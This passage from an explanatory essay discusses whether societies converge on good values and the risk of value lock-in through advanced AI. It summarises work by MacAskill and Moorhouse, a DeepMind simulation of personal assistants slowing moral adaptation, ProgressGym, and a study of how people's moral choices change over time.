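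It also matters who deliberates. Hanson thought we would still be adapting even if the economy doubled every year. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant the dominant actors in the economy. Everyone else might have to live with what those actors decide.

### Would enough time lead societies to good values?

Slowing down would be more attractive if societies tended to reach good values given enough time. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They accept that views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved, but consider this weak evidence that most people will eventually agree on what is good and want to pursue it.

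Past moral progress could have happened without any general tendency for it to continue. It may have been partly luck, since modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial economies to grow, and that advantage could disappear once human labour is no longer worth much. Or societies may have come to agree because trade and fear of conflict rewarded conformity. For example, the Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious ideal until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

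Even a reliable cause of progress might not work on the problems ahead. Many past improvements came about because mistreated people protested, went on strike and built movements, which chickens can't do. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people could design digital minds that never complained and even enjoyed their servitude, though that servitude might still be wrong. A slower transition wouldn't help chickens or such minds unless somebody else used the time to consider their interests.

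MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that more reflection may increase disagreement. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they each walk a hundred miles, they may end up very far apart. Most people have done little moral reflection, so they may agree today only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge. The evidence from the World Values Survey is, if anything, worse for optimists than MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. They think values have broadly been converging, but the analysis that Hanson summarised found that countries had moved further apart on most questions.

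A moral realist could reply that the two walkers are looking for the same place, and that better evidence and advice would bring them together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement is more likely if realism is true, but still far from certain, because people might learn the truth and not care about it. In his interview, MacAskill gives factory farming as a present-day example, since anyone can easily find out how farms treat animals but many people choose not to.

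### Value lock-in

If values change too little, mistakes become permanent. MacAskill says rulers and founders have often tried to lock in their values, but they died, and their successors disagreed about what they had meant. He calls the United States Constitution a partly successful attempt, because the rules a small group made in the late eighteenth century are still very hard to change, although the Supreme Court has reinterpreted them.

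Advanced AI could remove these obstacles. A government could write its goals into an AI system, which wouldn't age, and keep many copies to correct any errors or restore the system if its goals began to change. In the earlier calculation, the share of values replaced in each generation would fall from 1% to zero. After 5,000 years, all the original values would remain, including the mistaken ones. With this technology, European governments in 1750 might have made slavery permanent.

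Lock-in is a danger for gradualists in particular, because the easiest way to guarantee that values don't change too fast is to stop them changing. Hanson fears that people will coordinate worldwide to prevent strange futures, and that civilisation will then stay in the solar system and slowly decay. Mowshowitz agreed that global governance was very risky, but he would accept the risk to avoid an AI that destroyed everything of value. Lantz noticed that both feared a state nobody could escape, and that they disagreed mainly about which such state was more likely.

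MacAskill suggests giving new laws an end date as a safeguard. Since nobody knows how to treat digital minds, a society could adopt a legal framework that expired after twenty years and then start again. But twenty years could be far too long if each decade brought a century's worth of change.

Lock-in might also happen without anyone intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July 2026 Google DeepMind study by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a sixty-dimensional space. Another point represents the values that best suit current conditions, and it drifts or occasionally jumps. At each step, people explore at random, move towards the values of those they know, and move towards the best point by learning from experience. Their assistants pull them back towards their earlier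 values, because an assistant's picture of its user is always slightly out of date.

In the simplest case, with one person and a best point that moves at constant speed, the person ends up trailing it by (1/*w*)(1 + *a*/*u*) steps, where *w* is how fast the person learns, *a* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *u* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person. The study's standard settings are *w* = 0.05 and *a* = *u* = 0.1.

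| Assistant's pull (*a*) | Assistant's updating speed (*u*) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

Assistants with a strong pull also slowed recovery from sudden changes. After a large jump in the best point, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 stayed poorly adapted for the rest of the simulation. The second population kept using its assistants heavily because they still matched its outdated values.

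The effect grows if institutions respond to what people value, which makes the best point depend partly on the population. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". By their formula, if institutions adjust as fast as people learn and the assistants have no influence, the whole society moves at half the speed that outside conditions would set. It moves at a third of that speed with the standard settings and a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

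Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that both loosen their pull and update faster when a user falls behind. In their simulation, loosening the pull alone was not enough, because the assistant kept its old picture of the user and later pulled the user back. The remedy also requires a way to tell how far a person's values are from the best ones, which is what people disagree about in moral disputes.

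The model can't show that faster change is better, because it assumes that values should move toward whatever best suits current conditions. In Germany in 1933, the values that best suited conditions were those of the Nazi Party. An assistant that held people to their 1932 values might have saved lives, but the model would count it as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to old values can protect people when human rights are being eroded. Their model also has no births or deaths, so it leaves out how new generations replace old ones and applies only to shorter periods.

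### Can AI systems learn how values change?

An earlier project, *ProgressGym*, tried to prevent lock-in by teaching AI systems about moral change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems trained on present-day opinions would reinforce present-day moral mistakes. They gathered texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to train 18 language models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for the people of the time. They then used about 5,100 questions to reduce each model's values to 19 numbers.

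They tested how well AI systems could follow values as they changed from century to century, predict later values, and interact with the simulated people without holding back their progress. On the prediction task, a method that only adjusted the AI to each century in turn scored highest (31.7). Two methods that projected trends forward scored 31.3 and 30.1 under the same type of training. Under another type, one of the projecting methods did best. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the results give little reason to think that AI can yet foresee moral change.

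A deeper problem is that the scoring measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, and so assumes that later values are better. An AI given the values of the sixteenth century would have earned points for predicting the racial doctrines that later justified Atlantic slavery. The texts are also almost entirely in English. The models may be too modern, because each began as a present-day language model and was then trained on old books, and Qiu and colleagues found that they reflected historical trends only to a limited extent.

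Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how living people's moral judgements change by asking more than 400 participants which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw six of the choices repeatedly over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

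Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, for instance by considering fewer facts about each patient. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. An AI that followed every change would mistake fatigue for moral insight, while one that ignored every change would miss people who had reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal enough about why people changed them. The same problem would make Aaronson's 1% per generation hard to detect. Random errors largely cancel out across a large population, but if many people simplify in the same way, the average moves without anyone adopting a new value.
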